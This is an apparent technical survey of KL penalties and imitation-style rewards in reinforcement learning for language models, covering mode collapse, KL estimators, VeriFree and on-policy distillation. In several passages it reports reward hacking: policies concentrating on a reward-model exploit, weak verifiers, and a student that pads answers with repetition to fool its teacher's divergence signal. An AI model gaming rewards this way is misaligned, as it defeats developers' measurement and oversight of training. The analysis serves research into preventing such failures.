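Training with verifiers often makes a model better at solving a problem in a single attempt but worse at solving it at least once in many attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call this a central paradox of such training. If a model always tries the same method, more attempts don't help it solve the problem.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace the loss of variety to the objective itself. Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another cancels Z, which leaves

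ln( best(y₁) / best(y₂) ) = ln( ref(y₁) / ref(y₂) ) + ( reward(y₁) − reward(y₂) ) / β.

This limits variety in two ways. When rewards differ, even slightly, a small β magnifies the difference. At the common setting of β = 0.001, if two equally likely outputs have rewards that differ by 0.1, the best policy makes the higher-reward output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When rewards are equal, as they are for all correct answers under most verifiers, the second term vanishes, so two correct notes that start at 60% and 6% keep their ten-to-one ratio at any β.

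This is compatible with the proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The proof shows that every output the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero, but that probability can be tiny. In the example, the probability of the ordinary note falls to about one in 1,800 at β = 0.25.

Researchers also disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence is to blame. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the problem to reverse KL and trains with an approximation to forward KL instead. GX-Chen and colleagues answer that the usual picture, in which reverse KL picks one peak and forward KL covers them all, applies to models too simple to match the target. A language model is flexible enough to fit a target with several peaks in either direction, so what matters is the target. For reward maximisation with a forward-KL penalty,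 they show that the best policy is

β × ref(y) / (Λ − reward(y)),

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three notes at β = 0.25, this gives the ordinary note 7.5%, the better note 1.1% and the exploit 91%. Forward KL preserves more of the ordinary notes, but the policy still concentrates on the exploit. This doesn't rule out the method in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, which matches a target distribution and doesn't simply swap one penalty for the other.

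GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the best policy gives every good answer the same probability. Their method is called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA):

1. Set a threshold above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers in the current batch, find the one to which the reference gives the highest probability. This is the anchor.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer with reward(anchor) + β × [ ln ref(anchor) − ln ref(answer) ].
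4. Leave the other rewards alone, and train as usual.

The added reward exactly offsets the reference model's preference. The reference model writes the two correct notes 60% and 6% of the time, so with β = 0.1 the rarer note gets an extra reward of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, and the best policy writes both equally often.

In one test, the researchers rewarded a small language model for answering either "1" or "2". With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs settled on a single answer, usually "1", which the original model preferred. Some runs evidently settled on "2", which the formula doesn't predict, so chance during training must also affect the outcome. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers about equally often and were just as accurate.

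The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. On creative questions, MARA scored 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL on a reward model it hadn't trained against, compared with 1.28 and 1.32 for two standard methods. The standard errors were about 0.1. MARA also gave slightly more distinct answers, though mostly within the margin of error. In a drug-design task, it found 4% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, with no clear increase in structural variety.

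MARA depends heavily on the grader, because it raises the reward of the outputs that a KL penalty would hold back. If the threshold in the three-note example is 1, the exploit counts as good, and at β = 0.25 the better note and the exploit each get 46%. That is an improvement on 99.6% for the exploit, but only because MARA ignores how far a reward exceeds the threshold.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the problem to maximising average reward, which a KL penalty can counteract but not remove. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability under the policy, so that rare successes count for more. The policy then chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards, and the penalty is needed only to keep it near the reference. With the three notes, the policy would write the exploit 75% of the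 time. Like MARA, the method restores variety among whatever outputs the grader scores highly.

### Estimating the penalty

A language model has far too many possible outputs for a program to compute the KL divergence exactly, so it estimates the divergence from outputs that the policy has just written. There are three common estimators, which John Schulman described in a 2020 blog post. If ρ is the reference's probability for the sampled output divided by the policy's, they are

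k1 = −ln ρ, k2 = ½ (ln ρ)², k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

The two-note example from the first section shows how they differ. The reference model writes the common diagnosis 90% of the time and the policy writes each diagnosis half the time, so the true reverse KL is 0.51 nats.

| Estimator | If the sample is the common note | If it is the rare note | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
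| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| k3 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* explains that k1 is right on average but can be negative for a single sample, k2 is wrong on average, and k3 is right on average and never negative. The k3 values also vary less here, and k3 is often the best choice for measuring the divergence. However, training depends on how the divergence changes as the policy changes, and an estimator that gets the value right can still get this change wrong.

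The result depends on where the program puts the estimate. It can subtract the estimate from the reward, so that reinforcement learning makes outputs with a high estimate less likely. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, used k1 this way with an algorithm called PPO. The program can also add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training directly reduces, and differentiate the estimate along with the rest of the loss. GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same question, does this with k3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a well-known reasoning model, justifies the choice by noting that the estimator is unbiased.

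Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed why this justification fails. KL divergence is an average over the policy's own outputs. When the policy changes, the ratio ρ changes for each output, and so does the frequency with which the policy writes it. Differentiating the estimate on outputs that already exist captures only the change in ρ. The consequences differ by estimator:

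- With k1 in the loss, the average effect is zero. A policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the pushes cancel out, and the penalty adds noise without holding the policy anywhere.
- With k3 in the loss, training follows the gradient of forward KL. This still pulls the policy toward the reference, but toward a different balance between reward and closeness.
- With k2 in the loss, the gradient is correct, even though k2 gives the wrong value.

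For the three notes at β = 1, the resulting policy writes the exploit 15% of the time under the reverse-KL penalty that the developer intended, but 66% of the time under the forward-KL penalty that k3 in the loss actually applies.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, explain this by how strongly the penalty pulls on each sampled output. A correct penalty pulls with strength ln(policy/ref), while k3 in the loss pulls with strength 1 − ref/policy. If an output is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the correct strength is 4.6 and the k3 strength is 0.99, which stays below 1 however far the ratio rises. If the output is 100 times less likely, both pull the other way, the correct penalty with strength 4.6 and k3 with strength 99. The k3 penalty is therefore weak against a growing exploit and can cause sudden large updates when the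 policy samples an output it had almost stopped producing.

In their experiments on mathematics problems, training with k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty. Both k2 and k3 in the loss limited how far the model moved from the reference, but k2 kept it closer and made its rewards vary less.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested four arrangements on two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, again on mathematics.

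| Arrangement | Average gradient | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best scores |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable, with lower scores |

At β = 0.05, using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss gave one model average relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike its training data. The other model gained 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Adding either the k1 or k3 estimate to both the reward and the loss also gives a correct gradient, and in a further test both versions beat k3 in the loss alone.

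In discussing k2 in the loss, Liu and colleagues treat a whole answer as one action, but many programs compute the penalty separately for each token. Tang and Munos point out that this ignores a token's effect on everything that follows. If the word "lifting" makes a whole false history more likely, a token-by-token loss term penalises "lifting" only for being an unlikely word. Putting k1 in the reward and summing it over the whole answer avoids this.

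These results assume that the model learns from outputs it has just written. Large training runs often use outputs from a copy that is several updates old, and the program should reweight them to correct for the difference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO omits this reweighting from its KL term. Their corrected algorithm scored up to six percentage points higher on competition mathematics than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, but it included other changes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the correction.

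A different estimator may work better for other kinds of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right and whose output probabilities can only be approximated. Because k3 exponentiates the approximation error, it is unstable for long texts. On Sudoku puzzles, k2 gave the most stable training and the highest final reward.

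This makes older comparisons hard to interpret. A team that reports no effect from the KL penalty may have added k1 to the loss, and so had no working penalty to test. Tang and Munos found such errors in widely used open-source training software. They found that the error mattered most when the divergence was large, as when a model learns from a teacher unlike itself. It may matter little in a run that stays close to its reference, since the gradients are nearly the same there.

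### References fitted to a few demonstrations

The reference can also be an imitation policy, as in the Diplomacy and driving experiments. If that policy was trained on only a few demonstrations, the penalty can become enormous in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied this in simulated robots. A common kind of imitation policy predicts a bell curve for each action, with a mean and a spread. Near the demonstrations, the spread reflects how much the expert's actions vary. In unfamiliar situations it ought to be wide, because the demonstrations don't show what the expert would do there. But training only rewards fit to the demonstrations, so nothing keeps the spread wide elsewhere. In practice it shrank almost to zero away from the data, which made the policy's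 predictions most certain in the situations where it had the least information.

For two bell curves, the reverse KL is

ln(s₀/s) + ( s² + d² ) / (2s₀²) − ½,

where s is the policy's spread, s₀ is the reference's spread, and d is the distance between their means. Suppose that the policy has a spread of 0.1 and differs from the reference by 0.5. If the reference also has a spread of 0.1, the divergence is 12.5 nats. If the reference's spread shrinks to 0.01, the divergence is about 1,300 nats, and the pull toward the reference's mean becomes 100 times as strong. The penalty then overwhelms the reward and drags the robot toward an action that the imitation policy more or less made up.

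To isolate the effect of the reference's spread, the researchers varied only the spread and kept the mean actions fixed at a set that achieved 60% of the best possible performance. As the spread shrank, the penalty and gradients grew extremely large, and the robot learned slowly or not at all. At even smaller spreads, the numbers became too large for the computer to handle.

Setting a minimum for the reference's spread keeps the numbers finite, but the reference is still as confident in unfamiliar situations as in familiar ones, so it keeps pulling the policy toward bad actions. All the neural-network references in the paper's main experiments already had such a minimum, and training still went wrong.

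Their own remedy is to build the reference with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that grows less certain the further a situation is from its data. This makes the penalty strict near the demonstrations and loose elsewhere, so the robot can explore there. On a task in which a simulated hand opens a door, they compared references that had the same mean actions but different uncertainty estimates. Policies trained with neural-network estimates succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse, while the policy trained with the Gaussian process succeeded almost every time. On a running task, a single demonstration worked as well as 15. The method adds more training time as the dataset grows. Each round takes about four times as long with 15,000 data points, but only a third longer with 1,000.

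A problem similar to the one with the Gaussian process could arise with clinical notes. A language model fine-tuned on fifty cardiology notes may make very confident predictions even when the patient has a rash. A penalty for departing from that model would then punish sensible dermatology notes for not reading like cardiology notes. The model before fine-tuning is a safer reference because its probabilities come from much broader data.

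The direction of the divergence matters here too. In the bell-curve example, shrinking the reference's spread from 0.1 to 0.01 raises forward KL only from 12.5 to 14.3 nats. Cornelisse and colleagues used forward KL when they fitted their driving reference to 30 minutes of data, which would have protected them from this explosion but not from a reference whose preferred action was wrong.

### Choosing and relaxing β

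In OpenAI's first experiments with human feedback on language models, in 2019, the researchers chose a target for the KL divergence, and a controller adjusted β during training to reach it. As Lambert describes it, each update multiplied β by 1 + 0.1 × error, where the error was the relative distance from the target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 15, the error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2. Each update then raises β by 2%, so doubling it takes 35 updates.

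A target is easier to interpret than a penalty strength, and it makes runs comparable because they all end at about the same distance from the reference. But that distance may not be safe. In the three-note example, a target of 2.84 nats would lead to a policy that writes the exploit 72% of the time. Developers have mostly replaced the controller with a small fixed β. One popular training library has removed the controller, and another, Open Instruct, now uses a fixed β of 0.05.

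Higher values of β usually reduce performance when the reward is reliable. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, scores fell steadily as β rose from 0.05 to 1, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. This agrees with the tandem experiments described earlier, where a value of 0.1 did harm but 0.001 did not. The best value also depends on the subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a KL term in its objective but varies its strength by domain, using a weak penalty or none for mathematics.

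A developer can also relax the penalty during training, either by gradually lowering β, called annealing, or by periodically resetting the reference to the current policy. The two methods are closely related. If each round of training reaches its best policy, which then becomes the next reference, the formula for the best policy shows that each round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(reward/β) once more, so n rounds give the same result as training once with β/n. For the three notes, the exploit's probability is 15% after one round at β = 1, 72% after two and over 99% after four. Real training rarely reaches the best policy in each round, so the drift is slower, but repeated resets still remove any fixed limit on how far the policy can move from where it started.

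Resetting the reference model during training is an advantage if the aim is to keep improving. Liu and colleagues cite ProRL, a recipe for long training runs that resets the reference periodically. They credit the resets with avoiding the loss of performance that led others to drop the penalty, and the penalty with keeping the long run stable. Zhang and colleagues also update the reference during training. But if the penalty is meant to preserve behaviour that people have checked in the original model, resetting the reference weakens that protection.

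Since 2025, many recipes for reasoning models and agents have used no penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5, whose developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, which use neither a penalty nor a reference model. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a KL term in its objective but sets the term's weight to zero in its table of settings, so a penalty in a published formula may not have been used in training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics, dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference wouldn't both fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

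Lambert's main argument for dropping the penalty is that verifiers are much harder to exploit than reward models trained on human preferences. The best evidence on the trade-off comes from *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a project Lambert also worked on. *TMAX* trained small models to complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal. According to Lambert, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0. With this recipe, a 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult terminal tasks, rose from 20.5% to 29.6%.

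The team had to stabilise training in other ways. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps until the team computed the model's final layer more precisely, compared more answers per question and made the simulated computers more reliable. The last change could allow a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps to train smoothly to 1,000.

They also had to repair their verifiers. A stronger model judged that 76% of the original tasks had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 11% gave away the answer. Training on the repaired tasks led to a score of 65.6% on an easier version of the benchmark, compared with 59.8% for the original tasks. A team that drops the penalty without doing this work is relying on a verifier that may be much weaker than it looks. *SAGE* gives this risk as a reason to keep the penalty but adjust the reference to leave more room for exploration where several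 lines of reasoning seem plausible. However, a penalty isn't a dependable substitute for a good verifier, and in at least one experiment it failed to stop a model from cheating.

Many of the newer recipes instead limit how far the policy may differ from the copy that generated the current batch of outputs. That copy can be out of date, and the software that generates text may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Lambert says that in the terminal experiments, instability grew when a task took more than ten turns and was absent below five. The method that Ivison and colleagues use ignores tokens for which the two sets of probabilities differ too much. *DeepSeek-V3.2* ignores whole outputs if they scored below average and the policy has moved too far since generating them.

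Such limits control the size of each step but not the total distance from the original model. A policy that moves very little at each of 1,000 updates can still end up far from where it started. They can replace the penalty only where it was used to keep training stable.

A penalty toward a fixed reference can also stabilise training. *A Comedy of Estimators* trained models on outputs from much older copies of themselves, and runs without a penalty became unstable. A β of only 0.005 was enough to stabilise them, with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

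The case for a penalty remains strong when the reward model is trained on physicians' preferences, because the policy can learn to exploit such a model and the reference was never trained to do so. A small fixed β with k1 in the reward is a reasonable starting point. When the reward comes from a verifier that people have tried hard to fool, the evidence favours a very small β or no penalty.

The divergence from the original model is worth measuring even when β = 0. Lambert shows a run of about a million attempts in which the reward climbed while the unpenalised divergence rose and then fluctuated, and describes this as healthy. A very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model. The divergence can also indicate how much of its earlier skills the model has lost. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

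## Rewarding a match with an expert's answer or a teacher's predictions

Unlike a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to a policy the developer already has, a resemblance reward moves the model toward an expert. The simplest way to build one is to compare the model's text with the expert's.

### Text overlap

A model learns nothing from a verifier on problems where every attempt fails. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by rewarding the model for each step that resembles the expert's:

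1. Split an expert's solution into steps.
2. Show the model the problem and the expert's first few steps.
3. Let the model reason privately and then write the next step.
4. Compare that step with the expert's, ignoring the private reasoning.

The reward is

2M / T,

where T is the combined length of the two steps and M is the length of the text they share in the same order. Identical steps score 1, and a step in the wrong format scores −1.

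Suppose a specialist's step is "Suspected pulmonary embolism, order a CT scan today." A model writes "Suspected muscle strain, order a chest X-ray today." Each has eight words, and they share four ("suspected", "order", "a" and "today"), so the reward is 2 × 4/16, or 0.5. Another model writes "Probable clot in the lung, needs urgent CT." This has the right diagnosis and test, but it shares only the word "CT" and scores 0.13.

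The formula did better in practice than this example suggests. Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 hard maths problems, using DeepSeek-R1's solutions as the expert answers.

| Training | Average score on four maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| SFT on the expert's full reasoning | 16.6% |
| Verifier reward | 24.5% |
| Similarity to the whole solution | 25.9% |
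| Similarity step by step | 27.6% |
| Similarity step by step, then verifier reward | 28.3% |

These gains are small, and two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each. The step-by-step method also relied on a filter that discarded problems where all the model's attempts scored about the same. Without the filter, the method scored 24.7%, hardly better than no training.

A second experiment used 5,000 recordings of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing software. The researchers compared only the commands, not the explanations around them. When told which files to edit, the trained model fixed 14.8% of the bugs in a standard benchmark, compared with 8.4% for an SFT model built on the same base. The SFT model learned from different recordings, so the reward may not account for the whole difference. Still, overlap is probably a better guide to skill for commands than for prose, because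 there are fewer ways to write a working command.

The method needs demonstrations that divide into clear steps. It always starts the model from the expert's earlier steps, so it doesn't train the model to continue from its own mistakes.

BLEU, a formula from machine translation, can compare whole answers. With the usual equal weights, it is

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼,

where p₁ is the share of the answer's words that also occur in a reference answer, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on. The brevity penalty is 1 for an answer longer than the reference and exp(1 − reference length/answer length) otherwise. An answer half as long as the reference therefore keeps only 37% of its score.

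Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, first tested how often BLEU agrees with people. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. With five reference answers written by other language models, BLEU matched the user's preference 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. The quality of the references mattered a lot, and agreement fell to 60.9% with a single reference from a very small model. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, probably because the same result can be written in many ways.

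They then trained models with BLEU as the reward, using 5,000 prompts from a collection of mostly writing tasks. One 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four instruction-following benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 40.0 after SFT and 45.9 after training with the reward model. On Llama 3.1, SFT did slightly better than training with either BLEU or the reward model. Two co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as that of the model trained with the reward model in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

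The BLEU-trained model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", although the word occurs in fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues think training amplified a tendency the model already had. If they are right, a change in style during training doesn't always come from the expert. The model made only one pass through the 5,000 prompts, so we can't tell from these results whether BLEU would still work as a reward in longer training.

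Small changes to an overlap formula can let a model raise its score without giving a better answer. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) trains models to answer questions in languages such as Thai and Korean from English documents. One of its rewards is the share of the reference answer's three-character sequences that appear in the model's answer, which works in languages that don't put spaces between words. But the formula divides only by the length of the reference, so extra text never lowers the score and sometimes raises it by chance. The researchers added a length penalty to discourage very long answers.

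### The probability of the expert's answer

Overlap depends on the words the model happened to choose. Another approach is to measure how strongly the model's reasoning points to the expert's answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, do this with a method called VeriFree:

1. The model reasons about a question, and the program stops it just before it answers.
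2. The program inserts the expert's answer.
3. The reward is the probability that the model gives to this answer:

reward = policy(expert's answer | question, reasoning).

If some reasoning leads the model to the expert's exact answer 70% of the time, VeriFree gives that reasoning a reward of 0.7. A verifier that accepted only that answer would give a reward of 1 to 70% of attempts and 0 to the rest. The average is the same, but VeriFree's reward doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to sample, so training is less noisy. When several answers are right, the averages still match only if the verifier accepts just the expert's version. If the expert wrote "pulmonary embolism", VeriFree gives little credit to reasoning that would lead the model to write "PE".

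The method worked well on questions with short answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subject areas, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 33.3% to 46.9%. The same model scored 47.0% when another language model served as the verifier during training.

Long answers are a problem when the reward is the probability of the text, because that probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If a model gives each token of a 200-token note a probability of 0.8, the whole note has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Raising each token's probability to 0.85 is a substantial improvement, but the reward is still only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the difference is too small to affect training. The logarithm of the probability rises from −45 to −33, a change large enough to use as a reward signal.

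Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this problem. *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the tokens in the expert's answer instead of multiplying them, partly because one unexpected synonym can sharply lower the product. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, explains that this method also subtracts the score the answer would get without the reasoning, so the model earns credit only for what its reasoning adds. Another method, NOVER, ranks attempts at the same question by how well each one predicts the expert's answer.

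*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares these designs. The table gives its results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the expert's answer. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

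| Reward | Correct when choosing the most probable tokens | Correct when sampling | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Average token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |
| SFT, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |

The log-probability reward penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lowering the right answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces this reward by 4.6 nats, but reduces VeriFree's reward by only 0.01. A model trained with log-probability therefore spreads its probability over several plausible answers, which improves its perplexity but makes it sample a wrong answer more often.

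The results differed for long answers, which included mathematical proofs. VeriFree left the Llama model's predictions of the proofs almost unchanged. The log-probability reward improved them, but the model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and its perplexity ended at 3.04, the same as with SFT. The model had in effect stopped reasoning and learned to produce the expert's text directly.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely cause of the shortened reasoning. Before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability for the expert's answer, so training favoured short reasoning from the start. Penalising short reasoning, or strengthening the KL penalty, kept the reasoning long but made the predictions worse. In other researchers' experiments, a related method called JEPO eventually beat SFT on long answers, but the training was about ten times as long. For long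 answers, the comparison measured only how well the models predicted the expert's text, not whether their own proofs were correct.

Zhou and colleagues raise another objection to the log-probability reward. Training with it also raises the probability of the expert's answer directly, with the same weight however bad the reasoning was. In their example, the model reasons its way to 7 apples when the correct answer is 6, and training then teaches it to answer "6" after an argument for 7. VeriFree weights this part of the update by the answer's probability, so bad reasoning has little effect. Zhou and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for why log-probability methods had done worse in earlier work. If it is right, a clinical model could learn to argue for a muscle strain and then write "pulmonary embolism". A physician checking the diagnosis could not tell from the reasoning how the model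 arrived at it.

### A reward from a fine-tuned model

The overlap and probability rewards both need an expert's answer to every training question. A model fine-tuned on some expert answers can provide a reward for questions that no expert has answered. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, let it answer further prompts, and give each answer the reward

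ln( SFT model's probability / pretrained model's probability ).

The reward is positive if fine-tuning made the answer more likely and negative if it made the answer less likely. The models from before and after fine-tuning both stay fixed while a copy of the SFT model trains on the reward.

The previous section's formula for the best policy shows what this reward encourages. If the KL penalty holds the policy to the SFT model, the best policy gives an answer a probability proportional to

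SFT(y) × ( SFT(y) / pretrained(y) )^(1/β).

Suppose SFT on specialists' notes raised the share of notes with the right headings from 20% to 60%, and the share with the right diagnosis from 10% to 15%. When each property is treated separately, the best policy at β = 1 produces the right headings in 90% of notes and the right diagnosis in 22%. The reward amplifies every change that SFT made, especially the largest ones. If SFT mainly teaches format, as Lambert holds, most of the reward is for format.

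The results fit this account fairly well. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Mistral-7B, the model improved on SFT from 42.5% to 47.6% on a test of following instructions, but only from 46.5% to 46.9% on school mathematics. Llama 3 8B gained 13 percentage points on the instruction test, but fell from 25.7% to 18.3% on graduate-level science questions that it answered with written reasoning. Its score on the same questions without written reasoning was almost unchanged.

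Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an expert's reward. On this view, the SFT model's log-probabilities already contain a separate reward for each token, apart from a shaping term that doesn't change which policy is best.

Using the log-probabilities directly would favour short answers. A log-probability is never above zero, so every extra token lowers the total. At a probability of 0.8 per token, a 50-token note scores −11 and a 200-token note scores −45. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

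token reward = ln SFT(token) − ln half-trained SFT(token).

A token now scores above zero if the second half of training made it more likely, so answers are no longer penalised simply for being longer. The half-trained model has probably already learned the expert's format, so subtracting its log-probabilities may also remove some of the reward for imitating the expert's style.

In one example, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime. The researchers changed a correct calculation so that it multiplied by 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens hardly changed. This suggests that the reward can locate an error, though one example is little evidence of how often it does. Policies trained with this reward beat SFT on instruction-following benchmarks for four models.

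Li and colleagues also prove that raising this reward raises the true reward, within limits:

true gain ≥ measured gain − 2 × length × largest error in any token's reward.

For a 500-token note and an error of 0.01 nats, the last term is 10 nats, so a measured gain of less than 10 nats could occur with no true gain.

### Keeping the expert's variety

Log-probability has another flaw as a reward, even when all the answers are equally long. Suppose an expert answers A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. If the reward is the log of the expert's probability, A earns −0.69, B earns −1.20 and C earns −1.61. A model that copies the expert exactly earns −1.03 on average. One that always answers A earns −0.69, the best possible average. Training on this reward alone therefore teaches the model to give only the expert's favourite answer.

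The remedy is to add the policy's entropy, or variety, to the reward:

| Policy | Average log-probability under the expert | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert | −1.03 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Always answers A | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Answers A, B and C equally often | −1.17 | 1.10 | −0.07 |

Copying the expert is now the best policy, but only if the entropy term has a weight of exactly 1. With a weight of τ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the expert's probability raised to the power 1/τ. The model then answers A 66% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 99% of the time at τ = 0.1.

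Losing the variety isn't always bad. If A, B and C are diagnoses, only one is right, and the expert's probabilities match how often each is right, then always answering A is right 50% of the time, while giving each answer as often as the expert does is right only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. But a model that always answers A is much less useful if a hospital wants it to suggest several possibilities or produce realistic practice cases for students.

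### On-policy distillation

The sum in the table's last column is the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the expert, with a minus sign. Nobody can compute it for human experts, but a program can compute it for a teacher model, one token at a time. On-policy distillation uses this as the reward:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads it and computes a probability for each token, given the text before it.
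3. Each token receives the reward

ln teacher(token) − ln student(token).

4. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely.

Suppose the student has begun a diagnosis and gives "strained" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives it 0.01. If the student writes "strained", the reward is ln(0.01/0.4), or −3.7. If it writes "pulmonary", which has a probability of 0.05 under the student and 0.6 under the teacher, the reward is +2.5. Subtracting the student's own log-probability has the same effect as the entropy term, so the student has no incentive to keep only the teacher's most probable answer.

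The reward favours tokens that the teacher would be likely to generate next, whether or not they lead to a correct answer. It needs no verifier and gives feedback on every token. The teacher only has to process the student's text, which takes less compute than generating its own. The usual form requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, so developers often choose a teacher from the student's own model family.

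Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, note that recent open models such as Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use on-policy distillation. Their experiments, scored by the average over nine maths benchmarks, show how much the results depend on the pairing of student and teacher. In one pair, the models were similar in size and usually favoured the same next tokens. In the other, a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher whose predictions were quite different from its own.

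| Model | Similar pair | Dissimilar pair |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 37.1% | 6.9% |
| Student trained with a verifier | 37.8% | 16.3% |
| Student after on-policy distillation | 45.7% | 6.9% |
| Teacher | 49.2% | 36.6% |

Distillation from the similar teacher closed most of the gap and did much better than a verifier. The dissimilar teacher produced no improvement on average, although it was more than five times as accurate as its student.

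Developers can also combine the teacher's feedback with other rewards. In *Distill Where the Student Goes*, training on task rewards alone sometimes made models worse at answering in the user's language, by up to 27 percentage points. Adding the teacher's feedback prevented these declines.

### Repetition that raises agreement

Much of the failure with the dissimilar teacher came from repetition. In on-policy distillation, the teacher predicts each token from the text the student has written. After a sentence has appeared several times, a language model gives it a high probability of appearing again, so when a student repeats itself, the teacher's predictions come to match the repetition.

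Yu and colleagues call this student-induced teacher hacking. During training, the share of the student's answers containing repetitive loops rose from 17% to 48%. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. When the researchers varied the number of repetitions in loops that students had written, sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When the teacher had to continue such a loop, it kept repeating in 93% of cases.

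In one example, the divergence fell to 0.0004 nats per token. At that level, 1,000 tokens of repetition add only 0.4 nats to the total, about as much as one or two tokens on which the models' predictions differ moderately. The student can therefore fill an answer with text that incurs almost no penalty, without solving the problem. A developer who monitored only the average divergence would see it fall and might conclude that training was going well.

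Their remedy, called TIDE, gives up on the tokens where student and teacher already agree, and makes two kinds of correction:

- It takes the 20% of positions where the student most overrates the token it wrote, and limits how strongly each one can affect training. If the usual reward is r, the new one is 2 × (exp(r/2) − 1), which never falls below −2. The reward for "strained" changes from −3.7 to −1.7, while a reward of −10 becomes −1.99. Before this change, the most negative 1% of tokens contributed nearly half of the total gradient.
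- It takes the 20% of positions where the student most neglects the teacher's preferred tokens, and trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most probable tokens there. This is a forward-KL correction. It is necessary because the student gave the neglected tokens a typical probability of only 0.0002, so it would almost never write one and receive a reward for it.

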